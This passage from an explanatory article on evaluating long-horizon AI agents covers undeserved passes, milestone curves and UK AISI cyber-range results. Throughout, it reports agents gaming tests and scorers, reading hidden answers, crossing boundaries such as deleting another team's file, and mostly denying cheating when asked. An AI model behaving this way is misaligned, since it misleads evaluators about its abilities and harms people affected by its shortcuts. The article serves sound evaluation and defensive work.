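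The researchers also found a leak in one program for running agents on τ-bench. The program gave the model worked examples from the benchmark's own tasks. The researchers discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they excluded the results.

The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides newer figures for 20 models. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its results with figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

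| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. It also includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. These rates therefore don't measure the share of undeserved passes on other benchmarks. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A check on disk space alone would have passed that run, because the agent did free the space.

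The rate of cheating also depends on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. Builders therefore still need to test a new benchmark for cheating, even when the rate on Gray Swan's scenarios is low.

### Passes reached by luck

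An agent can also pass by a route that would be unlikely to work again. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such passes in runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified. They labelled each step as exploring the code, changing it, verifying the change or bookkeeping. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a branching map of known solutions. They scored each run from 0 to 100 on how much of a known solution it covered and how orderly its work was, with a fixed 10 points for passing.

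Of the 1,136 passes, 122 scored below 47, and the researchers called these 10.7% "lucky". The share ranged from 0.5% of passes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The lucky passes fall into five groups:

| What happened in the run | Lucky passes |
|---|---|
| The agent tried repeatedly until something worked | 42 |
| A partial fix got past incomplete tests | 41 |
| The agent made a short attempt and didn't verify it | 19 |
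| The agent found a valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| The agent searched for a very long time without focus | 5 |

The 15 unusual solutions show that a run can score badly just because it differs from earlier successes. The 41 partial fixes, which make up 3.6% of all passes, are more worrying because the agent may not have solved the problem at all. Most of the other lucky runs reached the goal clumsily, which may not matter to someone who only needs a working patch. It matters more to a developer who wants to train another model on successful runs, or to someone predicting how the agent will do next time.

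The cut-off of 47 is also somewhat arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues took it from a pilot study, where it best separated passing from failing runs, but that study used a related score with a different formula. Removing every lucky pass would only swap Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, in sixth and seventh place, in the ranking by pass rate.

### How many recorded passes survive an audit

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter, four-part test to recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. The benchmark's own grader had to pass the saved output again, the trajectory had to show how the agent arrived at its answer, and the agent must not have made a seriously false claim about its work. Five runs of the same task also had to land in the same score band (pass, partial or fail).

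| Condition | Passes that failed it on Agents' Last Exam, out of 84 | Passes that failed it on Terminal-Bench, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader confirms the pass | 34 | 24 |
| The trajectory shows where the answer came from | 31 | 19 |
| No seriously false claim | 7 | 12 |
| Same score band in five runs | 20 | 68 |
| **Passes that met all four** | **19 (22.6%)** | **76 (42.2%)** |

Some passes failed several conditions, so the columns add up to more than the total. An agent that passes four times out of five has done real work in those four runs, yet it fails the repeat test, so the low survival rates don't mean that agents faked the other passes. The first condition also rejects passes that the researchers couldn't regrade offline. Excluding those passes raises the survival rate on Agents' Last Exam to 25.7%.

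The condition that an answer must have a traceable source is the most relevant to cheating. Up to 37% of the passes on Agents' Last Exam failed this condition, compared with up to 11% on Terminal-Bench. These are upper limits because they include passes for which the method produced no verdict. People checked all 63 verdicts of no traceable source for two of the agents on Agents' Last Exam, including verdicts on failed runs, and agreed with every one. Such a verdict doesn't show that the agent meant to cheat.

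The method can also miss fabricated answers. Sediqin and colleagues inserted correct values into runs that the method had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 cases in which nothing in the run explained the value, but only 2 of 45 in which code in the run had written the value.

Terminal-Bench may do better on this condition because its tests check a working system and many of its tasks produce code, which leaves few answer values to invent. That would support checking the end state. But the method traces only answer values and can't detect code that an agent wrote just to satisfy the tests, which may explain part of the difference between the benchmarks.

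### Runs that must fail

Before release, a builder runs a reference solution to confirm that good work passes. Testing for undeserved passes requires the opposite, a set of runs that must fail. For the expense claim, the set might look like this:

| Run | What it does | What a pass would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Stops without changing anything | The starting state already meets the checks |
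| Talk only | Tells the employee that the claim is submitted, but creates none | The checks rely on the agent's word |
| Near-miss | Gets nine results right and one wrong | A check is missing or too weak |
| Adversarial | Looks for a way to pass without doing the work | The agent can reach the answers or the scorer |

The idle run takes almost no effort and would have exposed the problem in τ-bench. Its partial score also shows how much credit the benchmark gives for no work. In the expense claim, this score is zero because none of the ten results is in place at the start.

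Near-misses take more effort. The expense claim needs at least ten, one for each check, and some checks need several. For the approval check, one near-miss could have no approval, another could have approval from the colleague who shares the manager's surname, and a third could have approval that came after submission. The builder should also confirm that each near-miss fails the intended check. If the one with the colleague's approval fails only because the employee's message is missing, the approval check may still be broken.

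If *n* independent near-misses all fail, the builder can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 ÷ *n* of such errors would pass. With 30 near-misses, that limit is 10%. The estimate covers only the kinds of error that the builder thought of, so wrong results from real runs are worth adding.

For the adversarial run, the builder asks a person or a capable agent to pass without doing the task. The run should take place in an isolated copy because the tester is looking for ways around the rules. The effort can change scores a great deal. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points.

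### Putting the checks and answers out of reach

Tampering with the scorer and reading hidden answers need different defences. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) distinguished the two in a benchmark of machine-learning work, where an agent could raise its score by changing how the program calculates the result or by reading hidden test data. To detect both, they gave each run a fresh workspace, tracked changes to files and logged which files the agent opened.

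The builder can protect the scorer by running it from a clean copy on a separate machine after the agent has stopped. The scorer should take its evidence from records that the agent can change only by doing the task. In the expense claim, the approval has to come from the manager's own account, and the agent must have no way to write to the approval log. If a model judges part of the result, it should assess everything the agent wrote without following any instructions in it.

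Leaked answers are harder to prevent. The builder can keep reference answers off the agent's machine, but may overlook a copy. In KernelBench, correct answers once remained in the graphics chip's memory, where the code under test could reach them. Tasks on the live web are especially exposed because the agent needs a search engine and may come across the answers while using it. The US standards institute, NIST, calls this "solution contamination" when the information goes beyond what the agent would have in the real situation. For example, a programmer fixing a bug can look up documentation, but not a fix that hasn't been written yet.

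Keeping the tasks private, as Gray Swan does, makes leaks less likely. It also prevents outsiders from finding faulty checks, so a private benchmark needs independent reviewers who can see the tasks.

Hidden tests, a popular defence in programming benchmarks, may add little on their own. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, model judges and a program that detects edits to test files. Model judges were highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests brought minimal improvement.

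Another approach is to make cheating easy to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count without a human or model judge. However, the count covers only the planted shortcuts, and an agent that ignores them may still exploit other weaknesses.

### Reading the trajectories

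No set of failing runs covers every weakness, so someone also has to read what the agents did. NIST's centre for AI evaluation built a tool that searches old trajectories for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case it reported. NIST warns that the tool may still have missed some cases. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* urges other evaluators to search actively for cheating.

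If a share *q* of passes is undeserved, the chance that a random sample of *n* passes contains none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a reviewer needs to read 59 passes if 5% are undeserved and 299 if 1% are. Reviewers can reduce the work by starting with suspicious runs, such as passes that took unusually few turns or passes on tasks that almost every other agent failed. Zhu and colleagues also treat success on only the difficult tasks as a warning sign, because those tasks may contain shortcuts.

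Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

When a reviewer finds an undeserved pass, the builder should count it as a failure, fix the check and rescore every agent's runs. Rescoring only that agent would be unfair, because other agents may have used the same weakness undetected. Publishing the share of passes removed in review also helps readers judge how much to trust the rest.

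### When the argument holds

Whether finishing is harder to fake depends on how the easiest way to pass compares with doing the task. Each additional independent requirement makes finishing harder to fake if the checks reject both the starting state and near-misses, and the agent can't access the answers or the scorer. The expense claim can meet these conditions because the accounting system records the claim and only the manager can approve it. A research report judged by a model meets them less well because the agent produces all the evidence the model sees.

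If one of these conditions fails, a longer task can make the pass rate less trustworthy. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the agent really finishes, and *f* the share of the remaining runs that pass anyway. Then:

pass rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, and 5% of its unfinished runs pass anyway because of a weakness in the checks. On a 20-step task, it finishes about 36% of runs but passes 39%, so about one pass in twelve is undeserved. On a 100-step task, it finishes 0.6% but passes 5.6%, so about nine passes in ten are undeserved. The undeserved share rises because extra steps make finishing the task less likely without making the weakness harder to exploit.

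A low pass rate on a long and difficult benchmark needs the closest inspection, especially when a few passes are the only evidence that an agent can do the work at all. There are usually few enough passes to read them all.

Turn scores can also be earned without the work. The Mind2Web metric, for example, rewarded answering "click" every time. A single turn with an exact check can be harder to fake than a whole task with a loose one, so task length is a poor guide to how much to trust a score.

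## Recording where a run stopped when steps come in order

Even with sound checks, an average partial score doesn't show where the failed runs went wrong. If a task's steps come in a fixed order, a builder can record where each run stopped by using milestones, which are checks with a known place in that order. The last milestone a run reaches shows how far it got.

### Three agents with the same average

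The expense claim described so far lets an agent produce some results in any order. Suppose the company's software now enforces the order and lets the agent start on each of the ten results only when the previous one is right. The ten checks are then ten milestones. Three agents each attempt the task ten times:

| Agent | What happens in the ten runs | Average partial credit | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
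| A | All ten stop after milestone 6 | 60% | 0% |
| B | Six finish, four stop before milestone 1 | 60% | 60% |
| C | Two finish, eight stop after milestone 5 | 60% | 20% |

Agent A never links the claim's lines to their receipts (milestone 7). When a step fails every time, the cause is often a fixed obstacle, such as a missing tool or an instruction that the agent always misreads. The developer should first confirm that the reference solution completes this step. Fixing the step might still not produce any passes, because A has never attempted the last three milestones.

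Agent B fails to collect the four receipts in four of its ten runs and finishes the other six, so most runs would probably finish if B could find the receipts reliably. The developer should check how B searches the mailbox and whether the mailbox was working in the four failed runs.

Agent C usually gets the account codes wrong (milestone 6). The codes depend on the project, which the employee names only if the agent asks, so C may not be asking. Instructing it to request missing information could be enough to fix the problem.

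Reporting the pass rate next to the average separates these three agents, but it doesn't show where they fail. An agent that stops after milestone 3 in half its runs and after milestone 9 in the other half would also have a pass rate of 0% and an average of 60%.

### Logging where and why each run stopped

For each run, the benchmark should log the last milestone reached, the reason the run stopped, and the time and tokens (pieces of text the model reads and writes) used at each milestone. Agent software often doesn't keep such records. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a paper on logs for coding agents, notes that a team can read one failed transcript but can't look up which stage most often leads agents to abandon the work, because the tools don't record stages by default.

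An agent can also undo a milestone. If it corrects an amount after the manager has approved the claim, the system may cancel the approval. The log should therefore show when the run first reached each milestone and whether it still held at the end. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features in stages, separately reports how many of the runs that passed every stage at the time have final code that no longer passes.

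Reasons for stopping can differ sharply between agents. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering exercises, in which an agent has to work out what a program does from its compiled form. Of 852 failed runs, 50% ran out of budget, 25% gave up and 19% reached a limit on rounds of planning. Most of the others ended in tool errors. OpenAI's Codex model gave up in 98% of its failed runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of budget in 95% of its failed runs.

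The logged reason for stopping isn't always why a run failed. When Benkraouda and colleagues raised the budget from $3 to $5 per exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 14% of the exercises where it had run out of money. When told to keep going, Codex succeeded in 10% to 15% of the runs where it had given up. They conclude that these agents lacked ability more than resources, though a much larger budget might have helped more.

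An agent that keeps repeating the same failed action will eventually reach any limit set on the run. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) attributes 42% to 49% of its baseline web agents' failures to getting stuck midway, often in such loops. Logging how long a run had gone without a new milestone helps distinguish an agent that was stuck in a loop from one that was still making progress when it reached the limit.

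### The milestone curve

The builder can now count how many runs reached each milestone. Let *N* be the number of runs and *N*ₖ the number that reached milestone *k* and all earlier ones. The milestone curve plots the share *N*ₖ ÷ *N* against *k*. For the three agents, the shares are:

| Milestone | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 60% | 20% |
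| 7 to 10 | 0% | 60% | 20% |

A's curve drops at milestone 7, B's at milestone 1 and C's at milestone 6. Their averages are equal because the average partial score is the mean height of the curve. With *K* milestones:

average partial credit = (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*ₖ₌ₖ₍ₗₐₛₜ₎) ÷ (*K* × *N*)

The last count in the brackets is the number of runs that reached the final milestone. Two curves with the same mean height give the same average, even if they drop at different points.

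A curve can also distinguish between agents that almost never finish. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared robot-control programs on a block-arranging task. Two of them, π₀ and OpenVLA-OFT, had completion rates near zero, but π₀ got three-quarters of the way in 40% of its runs and OpenVLA-OFT in only 6%. If tasks differ in length, the share for a milestone should be calculated using only the tasks that have it, as *FeatureArc* does for its stages.

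### The failure rate at each milestone

The curve falls with every failure, so a late milestone always looks hard to reach. To find out how hard the milestone itself is, the builder counts only the runs that reached the one before:

failure rate at milestone *k* = 1 − *N*ₖ ÷ *N*ₖ₋₁

This rate is 100% for A at milestone 7, 40% for B at milestone 1 and 80% for C at milestone 6. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a navigation benchmark with ordered stages, uses the same counts and points out that the shares getting past each milestone multiply to the pass rate:

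pass rate = (*N*₁ ÷ *N*) × (*N*₂ ÷ *N*₁) × … × (*N*₁₀ ÷ *N*₉) = *N*₁₀ ÷ *N*

The intermediate counts cancel, so this holds even if failures at different milestones are related.

The product also shows which repair would raise the pass rate most. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 fail at milestone 2, 36 fail at milestone 9 and 24 finish. More runs fail at milestone 2, but the failure rate is higher at milestone 9, where 36 of the 60 runs that get there fail (60%, compared with 40% at milestone 2). Removing every failure at milestone 2 would raise the pass rate from 24% to 40%, while removing every failure at milestone 9 would raise it to 60%. Both figures assume that the rescued runs would then do as well on the remaining milestones as the runs that needed no rescue.

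Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, tested a diagnosis of this kind by experiment. One of their security tasks requires the agent to find a value, carry out other actions and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in only 6 of 15 runs and finished 5 of those 6. Its low pass rate therefore came mostly from failing to find the value, although it had looked like a failure to remember.

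The researchers suspected an obstacle early in the search. In each of 87 matched pairs of runs, they gave the agent a hint about it in one run and a message of the same length with no useful content in the other. The hint raised the share of runs that found the value from 65.5% to 95.4%, and the success rate from 64.4% to 94.3%, so nearly all the extra runs that found the value went on to finish. The same hint had the opposite effect on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a developer can't assume a diagnosis carries over to the next model.

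Few runs may reach the late milestones, which makes their failure rates unreliable. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) reduces this problem by pulling each rate towards the average, as if ten more attempts had failed at the average rate:

adjusted failure rate = (failures + 10 × average rate) ÷ (attempts + 10)

If only two runs reach a stage and both fail, the raw failure rate is 100%. With an average failure rate of 20%, the adjusted rate is (2 + 2) ÷ 12, or 33%.

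If no run reaches a milestone, the failure rate at the next one is undefined. Agent A therefore has no failure rate at milestones 8 to 10, and entering 0% or 100% there would be inventing a result. To measure a rate, the builder can start new runs from a state in which the first seven results are already in place. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes this for long tasks, with the starting state, visible history and budget fixed in advance. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in a model's own history can lower its later accuracy, so runs that start from a clean state may do better than runs that got there unaided.

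### Runs that reach a time or token limit

A run that reaches its budget limit on the way to milestone 6 has passed milestone 5, but nobody knows whether it would have passed milestone 6. Statisticians call such an observation censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) treats agents that reach a 20-step limit as censored and uses Kaplan–Meier curves, a method from survival studies. Each censored run counts up to the point where it was last observed and is then left out of the calculation.

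Suppose another agent makes 20 runs of the expense claim, and the budget cuts off ten of them:

| Milestone | Runs that start on it | Fail | Cut off | Reach it | Failure rate if a cut-off counts as a failure | Failure rate with censoring | Estimated share reaching it with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
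| 6 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 50% | 20% | 64% |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 63% | 25% | 48% |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 48% |

At milestone 6, ten runs have a known result and two of those fail, so the failure rate with censoring is 20%. The last column multiplies the shares that get past each milestone: 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.48.

The pass rate under this budget is still 3 out of 20, or 15%, which is the relevant figure for a user who will run the agent under the same limit. The 48% is an estimate of the pass rate without a limit. That estimate matters to a safety evaluator, for instance, because someone else might pay for longer runs.

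With so few runs, the estimate is also very uncertain. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) calculates intervals for such curves with Greenwood's formula. If *S* is the estimated share, *n* the number of runs with a known result at a milestone and *d* the number that fail there, then:

standard error = *S* × √(sum of *d* ÷ (*n* × (*n* − *d*)) over all milestones)

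Here the standard error is about 0.17, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 15% to 81%.

The method assumes that runs that reached the limit would have done as well as the others. This is often false for agents, because a stuck run uses more of its budget than one that is going well. If all ten of those runs would have failed, the share finishing without a limit is 15%, and if all would have finished, it is 65%. A builder can publish these two bounds with the estimate, or resume some of the ten runs with a larger budget to see whether they finish.

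Faults in the testing equipment fit the assumption better, since they usually have nothing to do with how well the agent was doing. Shao and colleagues lost 7 of 276 runs to such a fault in their study of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They recorded these runs separately from task failures and didn't replace them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an attack takes many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 runs and 22 steps on average.

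Mythos's ten runs averaged 22 steps, which makes 220 steps. The three finished runs account for 96 of them, leaving 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and finished no runs. The unfinished Mythos runs got only slightly further than the average Opus run, and about four-fifths of Mythos's six-step lead came from the three runs that finished.

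The figure of 18 is an average. All seven runs might have stopped near step 18, which would suggest a single obstacle, or some might have stopped at step 10 and others at step 28. AISI's chart plots the mean and the range from worst to best run at each token budget, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

Some of the seven may also have been making progress when they stopped. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at that limit, and AISI expected it to rise further with more tokens. But in the reverse-engineering exercises, few failed runs succeeded when given a higher limit, so builders need to test the limit's effect on their own tasks.

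Counting steps can also exaggerate how much of the work an agent has done. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026), Folkerts and colleagues had tested seven earlier models on the same range. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but they estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32 (43%). An expert would need an average of about 16 minutes for each completed step and about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

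AISI has since estimated that the whole range takes 20 hours. The best run in March did 30% of the work if the additional six hours all belong to the last ten steps, and 60% if they all belong to the first 22. A score weighted by human time therefore depends heavily on estimates that may change.

The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the March paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Mythos Preview didn't finish it in April either, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT, so AISI noted that the result didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. As with the value that Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely found, most of the evidence was about a stage before the one that tests the relevant ability.

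In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The three completed Cooling Tower runs were direct evidence that the model could handle the industrial part under test conditions.

Knowing where a model stops doesn't reveal why. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from the progress curves whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Starting new runs just before the difficult step would help separate these explanations. If the model still fails there, the step is probably too hard for it, but if it gets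 through, the length of the earlier work may have caused the stall.

AISI's newest results are for "Zero Energy", its hardest range so far, which has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the publicly available versions.

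GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra solved 11. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. That run is censored, so 11 out of 11 is a fairer summary than 11 out of 12.

Two models that finish every run have the same pass rate but can still differ in time and cost. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A log of the time at each milestone would show which steps the newer model completed faster.

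### How many milestones to set

If the expense claim task had only three milestones (a complete draft, the manager's approval and the finished claim), every failure by agents A, B and C would come before the first one. A developer would conclude that all three had trouble drafting the claim and would miss that one can't link receipts, one can't find them and one doesn't ask about the project.

It helps to put a milestone wherever a failure would need a different fix. If many trial runs stop between two milestones, the builder can add another there. AISI groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones under named milestones, the ninth of which is full control of the network, according to The Decoder. This grouping makes the chart easier to read, though the individual steps show more exactly where a run stopped.

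Each new milestone needs its own check, which could be wrong. Adding one also shifts the average partial score, as splitting any check does, but it affects the curve less because it adds a point without moving the others.

Milestones also have to be results that no successful run can skip. Benkraouda and colleagues divided reverse engineering into eight stages and measured the share of stages each run reached and how many it reached in a row from the start. On the easier of their two exercise sets, this unbroken sequence covered 16% of the stages in solved runs and 33% in unsolved ones, because many successful runs took shortcuts. Codex reached the largest share of stages of any model (62.1%) but solved the fewest exercises (44.7%), while Opus 4.7 reached 56.3% of the stages and solved the most exercises (62.4%).

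The same difficulty arises on a range like Zero Energy, where agents find their own way in. A builder can't list every step of an unplanned route, so the milestones have to be states that all routes pass through. Results that can come in any order require other methods.

### How to weight the milestones

Counting milestones equally is simple and needs no estimates, but as the March results show, it can give most of the credit for less than half the work. Weighting by human time better shows how much work remains, but the times are hard to establish. In a separate suite of shorter cyber tests, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

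How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, built 12 pairs of office finance tasks and found that arithmetic limited the agent less than finding files, using the right folders and delivering the results, steps a person might do in seconds.

Weighting by difficulty addresses this by giving more credit for milestones that more agents fail. The weights then depend on which agents the builder tested, and a step with a faulty check looks difficult. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a compromise for whole challenges, in which the company estimates their difficulty before each run and adjusts the estimate afterwards using the solutions and partial progress that models achieve.

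No set of weights makes a single average sufficient. Suppose the expense claim takes a person 30 minutes, with 16 minutes for the first five milestones and 4 for the sixth. When milestones are weighted by time, agent A now ranks first with 67%, although it never finishes a claim. C scores 63%, and B, which finishes most often, ranks last with 60%.

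## Finding the failure when the checks have no order

Milestones work only when each result depends on the one before it, but in many tasks at least some steps can be done in any order. In the original version of the expense claim, for example, the agent can save the receipts before or after it creates the claim. A benchmark can still check all ten results at the end and report the fraction met, but readers can't tell from that fraction where in the run the agent failed.

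### What the final state leaves out

Suppose a run fails only check 7, because the claim's lines have no links to their receipts. The agent may never have tried to link them. It may have tried, got an error message and moved on. Or it may have linked every line, deleted the draft to correct a date, and left out the links when it re-entered the claim. All three runs end in the same state and score 0.9, but the first calls for a clearer instruction, the second for a repaired tool and the third for a review before submission.

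Results from many runs can still show which repair would raise the pass rate most. For each check, the builder counts the runs in which nothing else failed:

pass rate after repairing a check = (runs that pass + runs in which only that check fails) ÷ all runs

Suppose 5 out of 20 runs pass. The check on receipt links fails in nine runs, but in eight of them another check fails too. The check on the employee's message fails in five runs, and in four of them it is the only failure. Repairing the links would raise the pass rate from 25% to 30%, while repairing the message would raise it to 45%, provided that neither repair affects the other results. A developer can decide what to fix first by counting the runs in which each check is the only failure. Someone still has to examine the trajectories to learn when and why the failure happened.

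### How OSWorld 2.0 built and audited its tasks

OSWorld 2.0, the successor to the desktop benchmark OSWorld, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks (Yuan and colleagues, *OSWORLD 2.0*, 2026). Each task has an unordered list of checks, with 27.25 on average. The benchmark applies them all to the final state so that agents can take different routes to a solution.

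A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself, and a second annotator reviewed every draft. The team also asked a language model for ideas, but its proposals tended to string unrelated operations together and leave shortcuts open. The team built 31 websites for the tasks that need them, such as a mailbox and a bank portal. In some tasks a new message changes the requirements while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

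Every task then went through three rounds of testing. A coding agent wrote tests for the scoring program, two people independently completed the task, and several strong agents attempted it. The team looked for credit that an agent could earn without doing the work and for valid work that the checks rejected. A check that covers only the stops on a route, for instance, would accept a driving route when the task asks for a walking one. Programs determine most of the score, and a model judge determines 11.53% of it. On a sample from 20 tasks, that judge agreed with people on 98.5% of the checks it decided.

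One task is to claim expenses for a conference and a talk, using a policy document, a mailbox, a bank account, an earlier claim and the company's expenses system. In one run of 493 steps, the agent read the account codes at step 9, found the employee number in the earlier claim at step 139, checked the charges against the bank account at step 249 and submitted the claim at step 492. It scored 0.76 because it used the wrong location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. A reader couldn't identify these mistakes from the score, because an agent could also lose 0.24 by mistyping amounts or skipping the bank account.

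### What the agents finished

Yuan and colleagues let three of the models send several actions at once. The table below shows the results of those runs. The last column can be calculated from the two scores, because every finished run earns full credit.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Output tokens per task | Average credit for unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | 43% |
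| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,100 | 42% |

GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but completed about six fewer tasks. Its unfinished runs got further on average, which made up for the smaller number of finished ones.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that extra computation raises partial scores but not completion rates, but their figures don't support this. Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was about 10% higher, and its completion rate was more than 50% higher. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of computation, because the two are different models.

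Snorkel AI, a company that supported the benchmark, lists results for the same model with different amounts of computation on its page *OSWorld 2.0*. With single actions, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of tasks in 150 steps and 13.0% in 300. Raising the limit from 300 to 500 steps increased its partial score from 39.8% to 49.1%, but its completion rate rose only to 13.9%. Claude Opus 5 appears twice at each level of reasoning effort. It completed 18.8% and 22.3% of tasks at the lowest level, and 31.4% and 44.3% at the highest. Extra computation can therefore raise completion rates, though the gain depends on the model and on how much computation it already has.

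Completion also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24.0% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but only 4.8% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes. None of the four models compared finished any of the 17 tasks of 163 minutes or more. The comparison leaves out Opus 4.8, the best agent. With only 17 tasks, a result of zero is compatible with a true completion rate of up to about 16%.

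As in Milsom's finance tasks, work that a person does quickly can be hard for an agent. Yuan and colleagues called a task hard for agents if five models averaged less than 0.3 on it. By this measure, 44.4% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour were hard. In one booking task, a pop-up window keeps moving, so its close button is somewhere else by the time an agent has studied a screenshot and clicked.

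Newer models do much better. Opus 5 has the highest result on Snorkel AI's list, completing 44.3% of the tasks with a partial score of 77.7%. Its unfinished runs earned about 60% of the credit on average, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task. According to Steel, a website that tracks agent results, this is a partial score on the tasks that can run offline. Steel also lists a partial score of 77.9% and a completion rate of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, from a run in which Anthropic modified the tasks and grading.

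These figures don't form a reliable ranking. The benchmark's June and August releases have different tasks and grading, which may be why Opus 5's two completion rates at the same effort are 13 points apart. The headline figures also differ, as Steel ranks agents by partial score because it separates them better, while Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed in full.

### Handled, blocked and untested

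To find out what stopped the agents, Yuan and colleagues identified ten kinds of difficulty in the tasks, such as following a tutorial, resolving conflicting information or noticing a change midway. They then examined the trajectories and gave each difficulty in each run one of three labels:

- **Handled**: the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it.
- **Blocked**: the agent reached it and failed because of it.
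- **Untested**: the agent never reached it, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it.

The label can differ from the result of the run. In a visa application, Opus 4.7 handled the difficulty by noticing that a financial certificate was insufficient, asking the user for a better one and checking the replacement. The run still lost credit because of a fault in the scoring program. In a browser game meant to test timing on a moving screen, GPT-5.5 reached the required score by adding a script that read the screen and pressed the keys, so the run succeeded without testing the difficulty.

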